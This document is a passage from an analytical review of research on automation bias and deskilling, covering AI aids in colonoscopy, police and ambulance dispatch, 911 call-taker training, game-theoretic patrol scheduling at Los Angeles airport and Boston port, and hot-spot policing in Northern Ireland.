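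Experience does not seem to offer much protection. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes related trials in which professional pilots received a false engine-fire message during a simulated flight. The researchers had reminded them of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway, though they then said in a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

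A second experiment in Skitka's report tested possible remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Adding a second person did not reduce either kind of error, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction or telling students in training that they must verify. The only remedy that helped was a warning that people tend to make these errors, with advice on avoiding them. It cut the average number of false instructions obeyed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six but did not reduce omissions. The second person in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve, much as a supervisor in a busy control room has other work, so a supervisor's approval may be a weaker safeguard than it seems.

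In the first experiment, students who said the aid had let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. A later experiment tested whether holding people accountable helps.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

All of these experiments took place in simulators or laboratories. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for deskilling in ordinary medical practice. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, the clinics turned the AI on or off depending on the date of the examination.

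The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained when the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence on doctors' unaided skill after they have used AI.

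The comparison has serious weaknesses, many of which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The new patients may have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture. Busier doctors may also have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel. The two clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which could partly reflect a return to normal after an unusually good period.

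Margondai and colleagues report a further objection, that neither adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because adenomas per examination did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43, narrowly missing significance, and advanced growths are so rare that the study could easily have missed a small change in their detection.

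The results with the AI switched on are harder to explain. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, lower than the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier, though the difference was not statistically significant. If the AI helped at all, something else may have made adenomas rarer or harder to find in the second period. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that AI can look helpful in trials partly because the doctors in the comparison group have become worse at working without it.

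Even if the decline was real, loss of practice is an unlikely cause, because the doctors still did almost half of their examinations without AI in the second period. Budzyń and colleagues also argue that the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly change over a few months. They use this argument to dismiss other trends over time, but it is an equally good reason to doubt deskilling. A change in attention fits better, and they favour this explanation themselves. They suggest that doctors who get used to help may become less motivated and less focused without it, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when AI was on. If attention was the cause, the doctors may have kept their ability but used it less.

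van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a published letter with the same title as the study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". They suggest that doctors with AI may watch less closely for growths and put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall or judging what they find. That would be a skill shift, but the Polish study did not measure those abilities. The letter recommends scheduled work with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. In their reply to this and other letters, the Polish researchers described their own study as hypothesis-generating.

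A longer study in Japan, by Okumura and colleagues, found no deskilling. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), it followed 53 doctors through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. Doctors who were already finding adenomas in at least 25% of patients kept improving in examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes this as the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill doctors. But it notes that the study covered one hospital and no beginners, and that the research team included developers of the AI. The hospital had AI in only half of its examination rooms, so these doctors had plenty of practice without it.

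*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a critical letter to the journal, points out a different problem in the same data. Doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers more often in the examinations without AI, and the rate for invasive cancer was more than twice as high. The letter suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to tiny growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Patients were not randomly assigned, so more of the seriously ill may have been examined without AI. But if the letter is right, a doctor's detection rate could hold steady or even improve while the examinations became less useful to patients. Judging police planners only on how well their patrols match recorded crime could hide a similar decline in the value of their work.

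### What carries over to police and emergency planners

The findings on checking apply most directly to dispatch, where people respond to a stream of similar events with a recommendation on the screen. A dispatcher might overlook an urgent call, for instance, because the software has not flagged it. Skitka's students could check the aid against gauges that were never wrong, whereas a dispatcher has to check it against a frightened caller or an outdated map. This takes longer and is less conclusive, so dispatchers may check less than the students did, and deferring to the software will sometimes be sensible.

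Deskilling is harder to detect in planning than in medicine because feedback on plans is slow or missing. A laboratory can confirm a doctor's findings, and the Polish clinics had detection rates from before they introduced AI. A sergeant planning patrols gets no such confirmation, and so may have had less reliable skill to lose. To measure any loss, a force would need its planners to produce plans without the software before introducing it and again some years later. Experienced colleagues could score both sets without knowing which was which, but the scores would measure how far the planners agree with experts, not whether their plans work.

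The variety of planning work creates a statistical problem as well. By the standard formula, researchers need about 800 examinations in each period to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop as large as the one in Poland. A force that polices 20 large events a year would take 40 years to reach that number, and the events would still not be comparable. Patrol plans and dispatch decisions are numerous enough to study this way, but researchers will have to rely on exercises for large events and evacuations.

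The variety of events could affect planners in two opposite ways. Software is more likely to fail in situations its designers did not foresee, as it did when Layton's pilots met the Texas storms. Event planners face such situations more often than doctors performing colonoscopies. But people stop paying attention partly because nothing happens, so a planner who has to adapt every plan to a new crowd may stay more alert than a pilot on a long flight. None of these experiments tested which effect is stronger.

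These studies also leave out people who learn the job after automation, for whom the disuse theory predicts the worst outcome. Casner's pilots had all learned to fly by hand, the Polish doctors had practised for almost 28 years on average, and even Volz's students mastered the dial before they used the tablet. Dispatchers hired after the software arrived risk never acquiring the skill, and a study that compares experienced staff before and after automation cannot detect this.

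## Experiments with police officers and emergency call-takers

Two experiments on police decisions each tested participants in a single sitting, with a tool they had never used. The results show whether people rely on advice, which helps to distinguish automation bias from confirmation bias. Nobody retested the participants after long use, so the experiments cannot show how skill changes over years. Two trials in ambulance control rooms ran for longer, and one of them provides some evidence about unaided performance.

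### Escape routes and police intuition

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested whether police officers follow a computer's advice or their own professional intuition. They sent an online survey with three scenarios to about 400 Dutch officers with experience of street-level work, and 124 completed at least one scenario, giving 294 responses. In each scenario, offenders had just fled, and the officer had to choose which of two places to go to in order to help seal off the area. A mock AI system, based on one that the Dutch police were developing, predicted the escape route and recommended one of the two places.

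In one scenario, two offenders robbed a cash machine and drove off to the west in a fast car. The system recommended sending a police car either to location A, close to a motorway entrance, or to location B, on a route into a neighbouring town. Officers interviewed beforehand had said that such robbers almost always escape by motorway, so the researchers expected A to fit participants' intuition and B to contradict it. They randomly varied which location the system recommended and whether it gave a reason. The reason for A was that robbers often flee by motorway, and the reason for B was that a police car there would stop them from reaching the town.

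Officers then rated their trust in the advice from 1 to 7. The table gives the averages across all three scenarios.

| Advice | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fits intuition | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Contradicts intuition | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted advice that matched their intuition 0.38 points more than advice that did not (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62), or about a third of a standard deviation. Giving a reason raised trust by 0.13 points, which could easily be due to chance (−0.13 to 0.40). Officers had noticed the reasons, since they rated advice with reasons as more detailed.

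Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias rather than automation bias, and that they trust and follow advice that confirms what they already thought. Even advice that contradicted officers' intuition scored above the midpoint of the trust scale. The evidence on following advice is weaker than the evidence on trust, because the researchers tested whether matching officers' intuition affected trust and whether trust predicted choices, but did not report how often officers followed each kind of advice. Each extra point of trust went with about 28% higher odds of following the advice. A 0.38-point difference in trust would therefore change the share of officers who followed it by only about two percentage points, from a base of just under 60%. Matching officers' intuition may have influenced choices in ways that the trust rating missed, but the published analysis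 does not show whether it did.

Another group of officers chose a location without any advice, but the researchers left this group out of the analysis because they did not need it to test their hypotheses. Its answers would have shown how often officers pick the motorway unaided. Without that data, readers cannot tell whether an officer who went to location B was following the computer or would have gone there anyway.

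If the finding on trust holds up, officers who distrust advice that contradicts their experience are a safeguard when the software is wrong, for instance because its map is out of date. But they will also resist advice that would correct a mistaken habit. If robbers in one district began to swap cars in the back streets, software might detect the change first, but officers who distrusted its advice would keep driving to the motorway. Officers would be most likely to miss errors that match what they already believe, and software trained on police records may well produce such errors. The same weakness could matter when a language model supplies false information, as Copilot did to West Midlands Police.

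"Bias" may also be too harsh a word. The scenarios had no correct answer, and officers whose experience is sound can reasonably give more weight to advice that agrees with it. Skitka's students, who obeyed most of the false instructions they received, had no professional experience to compare them with. Selten and colleagues add that automation bias occurs mainly where people have long used highly reliable systems, so officers who resist a new tool might stop resisting after several years of good advice.

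### Fuller explanations

The reasons given in the Dutch experiment were one sentence long, so a fuller explanation might have worked better. Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested this at Delft University of Technology with 180 lay people and 12 retired Dutch officers. They recruited retired officers because serving officers were hesitant to take part during the debate about the EU's AI Act.

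Each participant read a set of police notes about an area, chose a place to patrol, saw the AI's choice and then made a final decision. They did this eight times, with three minutes for each round. Some saw only the AI's choice. Others also saw its confidence level, which factors had counted most and whether a similar case had occurred before. This extra information appeared as text, graphics or both.

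None of the formats achieved the aim of improving appropriate trust, which in its simplest form means following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The retired officers picked the right place in about four of the eight rounds, and the lay people in about three. The retired officers therefore did no better than if they had always accepted the AI's choice, which was right in four rounds, and slightly worse than if they had always followed the notes, which were right in five.

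Retired officers who saw both text and graphics reported more trust in the tool than the others did (61 against 41, on a scale from −100 to 100), but they did not make better decisions. With only about three officers per format, this is little more than an anecdote, but it illustrates the danger that an explanation can make people more confident in a tool without making them better at judging it.

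The experiment's design made it hard for explanations to help. The researchers chose the correct answer for each round themselves, so an explanation could help only if it contained clues to when the AI would be wrong. Participants learned their scores only at the end, too late to work out which clues mattered. The task may therefore have contributed as much to the failure as the explanations did.

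The written comments show more about how people used the advice. Half of the retired officers said they reasoned for themselves before looking at the AI's recommendation, and some welcomed it when it agreed with them. This fits what Selten and colleagues found. Twelve of the lay participants said they just accepted the AI's answer when an explanation was hard to follow. One retired officer objected that "you cannot train a system to do policing", and probably no explanation would have changed that officer's mind.

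### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Copenhagen's emergency medical service tested an AI aid on real calls. When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher has to recognise it over the telephone, send help and talk the caller through chest compressions. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) studied a model that analysed live calls and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. Once the probability passed a set threshold, an alert could appear on the dispatcher's screen.

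On its own, the model detected more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did. Of the 169,049 calls it processed, 1,110 concerned a confirmed arrest. The model detected 85.0% of these, and the dispatchers recognised 77.5%. The model also raised many more false alarms. Only 17.8% of the calls it flagged concerned real arrests, compared with 55.8% of those the dispatchers flagged.

In the trial, a computer randomly displayed or withheld each alert. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the 318 cardiac arrests with an alert and 90.5% of the 336 without one, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest with or without an alert, roughly 20 seconds longer than the model.

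Blomberg and colleagues think that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts and needed more training in using them. The trial's design suggests another explanation, which is that the alerts had little room to improve recognition. The trial counted only cardiac arrests that the model had detected, and dispatchers recognised about nine in ten of those without help. Even if dispatchers had followed every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 percentage points, yet the researchers had chosen the trial's size to detect a difference of ten. By the usual formula for a confidence interval, the result is compatible with effects ranging from slight harm to a gain of almost seven points, most of the possible benefit. The trial therefore shows that a more accurate model does not guarantee a clear improvement in its users' decisions, but it does not show that the alerts were useless.

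Dispatchers also had good reason to doubt the alerts, since more than four in five were false. If they had followed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 more ambulances for each additional arrest recognised. Whether the extra ambulances are justified depends on who else is waiting for one, so it can't be judged from the model's accuracy alone.

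*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports that the tool did not explain its alerts. The police experiments give little reason to think that explanations would have changed the result.

The same dispatchers took calls with and without alerts. Blomberg and colleagues warn that the dispatchers may have learned from the alerts and become better at recognising cardiac arrests without them, which would have hidden some of the alerts' benefit. Such learning would be the opposite of deskilling, but the trial did not test for it. The dispatchers also had plenty of unaided practice, because overloaded servers stopped the model from processing a quarter of all calls.

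### Choosing between waiting patients

Swedish dispatchers were much more willing to take a model's advice. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied cases where one ambulance became free while at least two low-priority patients were waiting. In a random selection of these cases, a computer marked the patient whom the model ranked as most at risk. The researchers counted a decision as correct if the ambulance went first to the patient whose vital signs turned out to be the worst.

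Across 1,245 such situations, dispatchers chose correctly 68.3% of the time with the aid and 62.5% without it. Random choices would have been correct 55.7% of the time, and always following the model 72.2%. The improvement was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), and Spangler and colleagues warn that rerunning their method of filling in missing data could change whether it is significant. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, reviewed 18 studies published since 2021 and found only two randomised trials: this Swedish one, which they rated as having a high risk of bias, and the one in Copenhagen, about which they had some concerns.

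The evidence that dispatchers relied on the model is much stronger. Those who saw its ranking sent the ambulance to the patient it ranked first 81% of the time, compared with 54% for those who did not see it. Some dispatchers seem to have repeated the request when the computer assigned them to decide without the ranking. The result probably differs from Copenhagen's partly because the Swedish dispatchers had to send the ambulance to someone, so following the model did not tie up an extra vehicle. Following it was also quicker, with the typical time from requesting a comparison to sending the ambulance falling from 202 seconds to 96. This may mean that dispatchers discussed the patients less with the nurses who had taken the calls.

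The screen also showed the model's confidence, with red for high and orange for low. The model's choice was correct 78.5% of the time when its confidence was high and 67.4% when it was low, but dispatchers followed it almost equally often in both cases (81.7% and 80.3%). There is no sign that they used the colour to decide when to rely more on their own judgement. Together with the police experiments, this suggests that telling people more about a recommendation does little by itself to make them rely on it more selectively.

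The trial ran for almost four years, long enough for unaided performance to change. Spangler and colleagues checked whether decisions made without the aid improved over time, as they would if dispatchers were learning from the model. They found no trend in either direction, but this is only weak evidence against deskilling. The margin of error is wide enough that the odds of a correct unaided decision could have fallen by about half over the whole period. Dispatchers also worked without the aid in almost half of the situations, so they stayed in practice, much as the doctors in Poland and Japan did. And they had little measurable skill to lose, because their unaided choices were only about seven percentage points better than chance.

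### Training 911 call-takers with AI

AI can also give people practice. American 911 centres are short of staff, and training one recruit can take up to 720 hours of one-to-one instruction by experienced colleagues. In *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI*, Chen and Ma (2026) describe a system they built with Nashville's emergency communications department to take over part of this instruction.

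A trainer chooses an incident, such as a house fire, and a type of caller, who might be panicking or speak little English. The trainee answers an ordinary telephone and talks to a language model playing the caller. Afterwards the system reports which steps of the protocol the trainee completed or missed, and quality assurance staff check its report against the recording. The developers turned 1,651 protocol requirements into formal rules for assessing calls, and use a language model only to answer narrow questions, such as whether the trainee asked for the address within the first three turns. On 1,244 real calls, this approach matched experts' assessments about 95% of the time, compared with 88% for the best system that relied on a language model alone.

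Over six months, 190 people used the system for 1,120 training sessions. Chen and Ma measured how much people used it, how well they followed the protocol in simulated calls and how often they blamed the software for their own mistakes. One trainee reported an error because the system had given no credit for verifying an address, but the recording showed that the trainee had asked for the address and never confirmed the spelling or the cross-streets. Reviewers found that in 28% of error reports, the trainee had similarly blamed the software for their own mistake. Trainees disputed more of their mistakes as scenarios became harder. When the developers changed the feedback to mention what trainees had done well, the share who finished the hardest scenarios rose from 76% to 89%.

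None of these outcomes shows that the trainees became better call-takers. The study had no comparison group trained in the usual way, and Chen and Ma acknowledge that they did not measure whether practice carried over to live calls. They suggest that future studies follow trainees' certification, retention and performance on real calls. The scores also reward following the protocol, so they may not measure the skill of noticing that a call does not fit it. Still, the system tells trainees after each call what they got wrong, feedback that Volz's students lacked when they practised without learning their results.

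A second Nashville project, described in *PACE* (Chen, Zhang and Ma, 2026), uses software to choose what each trainee should practise next. The software estimates the trainee's mastery of 1,053 separate skills, assumes that each skill fades without use, and schedules practice before it is lost. This is close to what Bainbridge recommended for operators of automated plants. Chen and colleagues tested the software on language models playing the part of fast learners, and report that these simulated trainees reached competence in 19.5% fewer sessions than with the best rival system. The test favoured PACE because the researchers had given the simulated trainees forgetting rates of the kind it is designed to estimate.

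PACE is meant to build the skills of new call-takers, but the evidence from people concerns their trainers. Its recommendations matched trainers' past decisions in 881 of 923 cases, and 21 training officers and call-takers rated it as helpful. The researchers estimate that it could cut the time needed to review a practice call and respond to it from almost 12 minutes to 34 seconds. Much of that saving would come from time trainers now spend going through the call and working out why the trainee went wrong. If trainers come to accept the software's diagnosis without doing this themselves, their own skills could erode.

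## Machine-made patrol plans compared with human ones

The experiments with police and dispatchers tested single decisions. Comparing whole plans can show how good human planning was before software replaced it. The clearest cases come from guarding airports and ports against terrorists, where planners try to be unpredictable and mathematicians can calculate the best schedule for a given set of assumptions.

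### Patrolling against someone who is watching

In Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random* (2008), James Butts, a senior police official at Los Angeles's airports, says terrorists may study a target for 18 to 36 months before they act. A weekly rota repeats nearly 80 times in 18 months, which gives an observer many chances to learn it.

Game theorists, who study decisions that depend on what other people will do, call this situation a Stackelberg game. A leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it and picks the best response. In security scheduling, the police are the leader and the attacker is the follower. The police can set the odds of guarding each site in advance, then use those odds to pick each day's patrols at random. An attacker who watches may learn the odds but cannot predict where the patrol will be tomorrow.

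Suppose one patrol can guard either site A or site B. It prevents any attack on the site it is guarding, but an attack on the other site does 8 units of damage at A or 4 at B. If the patrol spends a share *p* of its time at A, an attack on A does 8(1 − *p*) units of damage on average, and an attack on B does 4*p*. The attacker will choose the site where the average damage is larger, so the police should make the two equal. Solving 8(1 − *p*) = 4*p* gives *p* = 2/3. The average damage is then about 2.67 units at either site, and any other split would raise it at one of them.

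| Plan | Time at A | Loss if attacker picks A | Loss if attacker picks B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed alternation that the attacker can read | 50% | 8 (on a day when the patrol is at B) | 4 (on a day when the patrol is at A) | 8 |
| Coin toss each day | 50% | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Weighted odds, correct values | 67% | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Weighted odds, B wrongly valued at 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

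Alternation and the coin toss both put the patrol at A half the time, but an attacker who has worked out the alternation can predict when A will be empty and attack then.

In the last row, the planner gives the program a wrong value. The planner thinks an attack on B would do only 2 units of damage, so the program solves 8(1 − *p*) = 2*p* and sends the patrol to A 80% of the time. It reports an expected loss of 1.6. But an attacker who knows what B is really worth will strike there, and the true expected loss is 3.2, twice the reported figure. The schedule would look as random as a correct one, so nobody could find the mistake by reading it.

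Even so, the mistaken schedule in this example is better than a coin toss, however badly the planner underestimates B. The program does worse only if the planner thinks B is worth more than A, and so leaves A empty more than half the time. Planners now need to be good at valuing sites, rather than at drawing up a rota without an obvious pattern.

### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

In August 2007, the airport police in Los Angeles began using a program called ARMOR to decide which approach roads should have vehicle checkpoints. That November they also began using it to assign dog teams to terminals. Pita, Jain and colleagues describe in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* how they built the program and what they asked of the police.

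For each schedule, planners enter the number of checkpoints, the length of each time slot and the number of days to cover. The program also needs much harder estimates. For every road and type of attacker, someone has to estimate how much damage an attack would do, how likely a checkpoint is to catch the attacker in that road's traffic, and what the attacker would gain. The attacker's gain is not exactly the defender's loss, because even an attacker who gets caught may welcome the publicity. Someone also has to estimate how likely each type of attacker is, from amateurs to well-financed groups. The researchers obtained these values in sessions with security experts.

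ARMOR then searches for the odds that give the police the best average result, assuming that each type of attacker will observe those odds and respond in its own best interest. The largest problem, for the dog teams, had 784 possible assignments and four types of attacker, far too much to work out by hand. The program then uses the odds to draw a schedule at random. In an example with three roads and two checkpoints, it might choose roads A and B 70% of the time and each of the other pairs 15% of the time. Road C, the least important, would still have a checkpoint 30% of the time.

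Officers can force a checkpoint, forbid one or require at least one within a set of time slots. Pita and colleagues meant these options for rare cases, such as specific intelligence about a road, because an officer who used them often would bring back a human pattern. The program warns officers who force an unlikely combination or forbid a likely one, but keeps their changes.

Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) report in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* that officers did not change the schedules, and suggest that this shows confidence in the program. Leaving the schedules alone may also have been wise, given Meehl's warning that people overrule formulas too often. But any single day's schedule is defensible when schedules are drawn at random, so officers have little to object to. The fact that they made no changes therefore does not show whether they would recognise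 a day when a change was needed.

The police's own schedules had been poor by the standard of the game. Before ARMOR, the police ran one checkpoint a day and left it in place all day. Its location followed a fixed, repeating order, so anyone who had learned it could work out the location from the date. The order also ignored which roads led to the most valuable targets. Kahneman and Klein's conditions help explain why experience had not corrected these faults. Attacks are so rare that a planner could use a predictable rota for an entire career without seeing any sign that it was a mistake.

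It is harder to establish how much safer ARMOR made the airport. Pita and colleagues compared its schedules with random ones that gave every option equal odds. With a single checkpoint and a particular mix of attackers, the police scored −1.72 with ARMOR and −2.11 with equal odds. Three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule also scored better than six teams assigned to terminals with equal odds. However, the researchers calculated these scores from the same values that ARMOR had used to choose its schedules. The program picks the highest-scoring odds, so it could not have scored lower than equal odds. Like the reported loss of 1.6 in the two-site example, these scores are right only if the values are.

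Taylor and colleagues tested whether errors in the values would matter by multiplying all the police's losses from successful attacks by four. The schedules barely changed. But this test raised every site's value by the same proportion. In the two-site example, raising the values from 8 and 4 to 32 and 16 would also leave the patrol at A two-thirds of the time. An error matters when it makes one site's value wrong relative to another's, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that arbitrary changes in the values can produce arbitrary changes in the schedule.

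The researchers also report laboratory experiments in which paid volunteers played attackers trying to steal treasure guarded by pirates. Schedules like ARMOR's protected the treasure better than guarding every site with equal odds in every condition, including some in which the volunteers could not observe the guards perfectly. This is evidence that the method works against people as well as against an ideal attacker. But the researchers told the volunteers what each site was worth, so these experiments did not test the planners' ability to value sites either.

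Results from the airport are ambiguous. Around the time ARMOR was introduced, a larger security budget allowed the police to run several checkpoints a day, and they also began moving checkpoints during the day. Police found guns in seven stops in January 2009, but nobody knows how many guns got past the checkpoints that month or how many the old rota would have found. If ARMOR deterred an attack, there would be no record of it.

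### Patrol boats in Boston

The US Coast Guard began using a similar program, PROTECT, in the port of Boston in April 2011. It schedules when each boat patrol starts, which areas it visits and what the crew does in each. The paper *PROTECT*, by An, Shieh and colleagues, compares actual patrols before and after the change, a comparison the Los Angeles researchers did not publish.

When people drew up the schedules, patrols peaked on one day of the week and were scarce on another. Crews also visited some of the more valuable areas often on some days and seldom on others. With PROTECT, the quiet day disappeared and the more valuable areas received more visits throughout the week. The human planners had therefore struggled both to avoid patterns and to match patrols to the importance of the sites, even though the second task requires no randomness.

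The comparison is slightly imperfect because the Coast Guard merged some of the patrol areas when it introduced the program. The area with by far the most visits afterwards contained the boats' base, where every patrol has to start and finish, which partly explains the high number.

A Coast Guard team that plays the part of terrorists assessed the port before and after the change and judged that the patrols had become a better deterrent. But the same team had also given boat crews better guidance on how to patrol. An and colleagues credit the improvement to the program and the guidance together, and the evaluation did not separate their effects. Crews also began reporting illicit activity, which nobody had documented before. This may be because they were in better places or because the new guidance led them to look more carefully.

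A contracted company of risk analysts, rather than the Coast Guard's own planners, assigned values to the sites based on factors such as economic damage, injury and loss of life. Bovens and Zouridis found that discretion in Dutch agencies moved to the people who designed the systems, and in Boston an important part of it moved outside the organisation. Planners would need to know the port well enough to notice if the company undervalued a ferry terminal, and they might gradually lose that knowledge if they no longer had to think about where to send the boats. Defense Media Network reports that refinements allowed Coast Guard staff to consider how the values affected the schedule, which would help them check the company's work.

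Someone also had to judge how rational an attacker would be. ARMOR assumed that attackers always choose their best option. PROTECT assumes that they tend to choose better targets but sometimes make mistakes. A number in the program sets how often they do, which a planner drawing up a rota by hand would not have had to specify. Coast Guard specialists in terrorist behaviour suggested a broad range for this number, and the researchers chose the value within it that gave the best average result.

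Planners also needed to learn how random schedules behave. One complained that the program kept sending boats to the same area, but that area was worth about ten times as much as the ones it rarely chose. Another complaint was that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. during a 60-day test. A program that picks one start time a day from 24 equally likely hours will miss about two of those hours over 60 days on average, so the gaps were to be expected. The researchers had to prepare a briefing on probability for people with no background in it. A planner without this knowledge might try to fix a good schedule and end up making it predictable.

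There is some evidence that the Coast Guard learned from building the model. Staff had to explain why crews did what they did at each site and whether it was enough, and the Coast Guard developed new tactics as a result. The researchers at first treated a site as either covered or not, and later added several activities of different lengths. Boat crews also objected that being given a list of individual targets was micromanagement, so the researchers grouped nearby targets into areas. The dog handlers in Los Angeles had similarly preferred a looser schedule that let them respond to events. But these lessons came from helping to build the systems, and a planner who arrived years later and only printed the schedule would not have learned them.

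It is unclear whether either agency still uses its program. Evaluations of ARMOR at the airport date from 2008 and 2010. On an undated web page, the U.S. Coast Guard says that Boston "continues using PROTECT", but the page's opening matches that of the agency's *Resource Allocation Modeling Through Game Theory* (2012). If a station has stopped using the program, its current patrols would show whether planners learned to avoid patterns or went back to them.

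This kind of planning is unusually simple to do by hand if the software fails, because staff need only a printed list of the odds and a way to draw from it, not the old skill. In the two-site example, a planner could roll a die each morning and send the patrol to A on any number from one to four. The station would need to keep the ability to revise the odds when a site's value changes. Its planners could practise this by valuing the sites before they see the analysts' figures, and then discussing the largest differences.

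### Officers' hot spots in Northern Ireland

Ordinary patrol planning has no calculated best answer, so researchers have to compare plans with recorded crime. In 2019, Macbeth and Ariel made this comparison for areas that officers in the Police Service of Northern Ireland had marked for extra patrols. They concluded that the officers' areas were "nearly always misplaced" and that police should rely on statistical forecasts to decide where to patrol. Macbeth's 2015 master's thesis on the same comparison, *Evidence-Based vs. Experience-Based Targeting of Crime and Harm Hotspots in Northern Ireland*, gives detailed figures that support a milder conclusion.

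The study covered 19,217 stretches of street in the north-west of the region. During 2014, officers drew 79 areas on a digital map as part of their normal work, usually for about four weeks each, which makes the data more realistic than survey answers. Macbeth then used the year's records to identify 263 hot streets, where the count of crimes and antisocial behaviour was more than one standard deviation above the average for streets that had any. The officers' areas included 4,070 streets but only 99 of the hot ones, so they missed 62% of the hot streets.

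Macbeth also reports that more than 97% of the streets in the officers' areas were not hot, mainly because the areas were large. Only 263 streets were hot, so if officers had marked 4,070 streets and included every hot one, about 94% of the streets they marked would still not have been hot.

The officers also did better than chance. They marked about a fifth of all streets, and a random fifth would have contained about 56 hot streets instead of 99. The odds ratio was 2.28, which means that the odds of being in a marked area were more than twice as high for a hot street as for any other. The thesis wrongly describes this ratio as meaning that the officers picked the wrong streets more than twice as often as the right ones. The exception was Londonderry, where more than half of the incidents were recorded and officers did no better than chance.

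A count of incidents on each street in the previous year might well have done better than the officers, because the counts for 2013 and 2014 were strongly correlated (r = 0.84). But the thesis did not test this. It identified the hot streets from the 2014 records, most of which did not exist when officers drew their areas, and Macbeth acknowledges that the study did not show which method predicts more future crime. The advantage of past counts would also depend on the offence. For domestic burglary, the correlation between the two years was close to zero, though partly because Macbeth left out streets that had no burglaries in the three years of the study.

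Many of the areas were not predictions of crime hot spots. Officers drew 35 of the 79 for various reasons, including road accidents, drugs, rural crime and the threat from terrorists. These areas were large and accounted for most of the streets marked. An officer who asked for patrols on a road with frequent crashes may have been right, but the comparison counts every quiet street along it as a mistake. An area drawn to deal with four weeks of burglaries could also have been well placed even if none of its streets was a hot spot over the whole year.

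Recorded crime is also a flawed measure for other reasons. Macbeth notes that people who reject the legitimacy of the police in Northern Ireland may not report crimes to them, so some streets may appear to have less crime than they do. The analysis left out domestic and sexual offences and homicides. The researcher compared the marked areas with crime records from the same year, so if extra patrols prevented crime there, those areas would have looked like poor choices. Patrols can also make an area look like a better choice, because officers record more of the crime they are there to see.

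The records also do not show where patrols ought to go. Weighting offences by their typical prison sentence length produced a different, shorter list of 164 streets, 59 of which were in the officers' areas. These streets also changed more from year to year, so serious harm is harder to forecast than the number of incidents. Police managers faced pressure to divide patrols equally between nationalist and unionist communities, which Macbeth considers methodologically unsound. An equal split is unsound as a way to find crime, but a commander might still decide that both communities need to see the police treating them fairly.

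Macbeth and Ariel think that officers' judgement is better suited to choosing what to do at a hot spot than to finding one. If so, software that finds the hot spots would shift officers' skill and effort towards working out why a street has so much crime and how to respond. This is plausible because officers can see causes that a count of offences leaves out. But Macbeth and Ariel's comparison tested only where officers wanted to patrol, not how well they chose a response. Finding out what officers actually do in areas picked by software takes fieldwork, such as that done alongside an experiment in Philadelphia.

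### Forecasting tournaments

Macbeth judged the officers' areas against simple counts of crime from the same year. Forces may now also be able to compare their planners with AI systems that forecast events. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI systems and professional forecasters give probabilities for the same future events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, far too small a difference to show that the professionals were better (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

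Individually, four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every AI system. The choice of system also mattered a great deal. When Wilson combined all 274 systems into one team, the team lost to the professionals by 12 points per question, so a police force could not assume that whatever product it bought would forecast as well as the best ones. A second comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, agrees with the main result, as its title indicates. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions.

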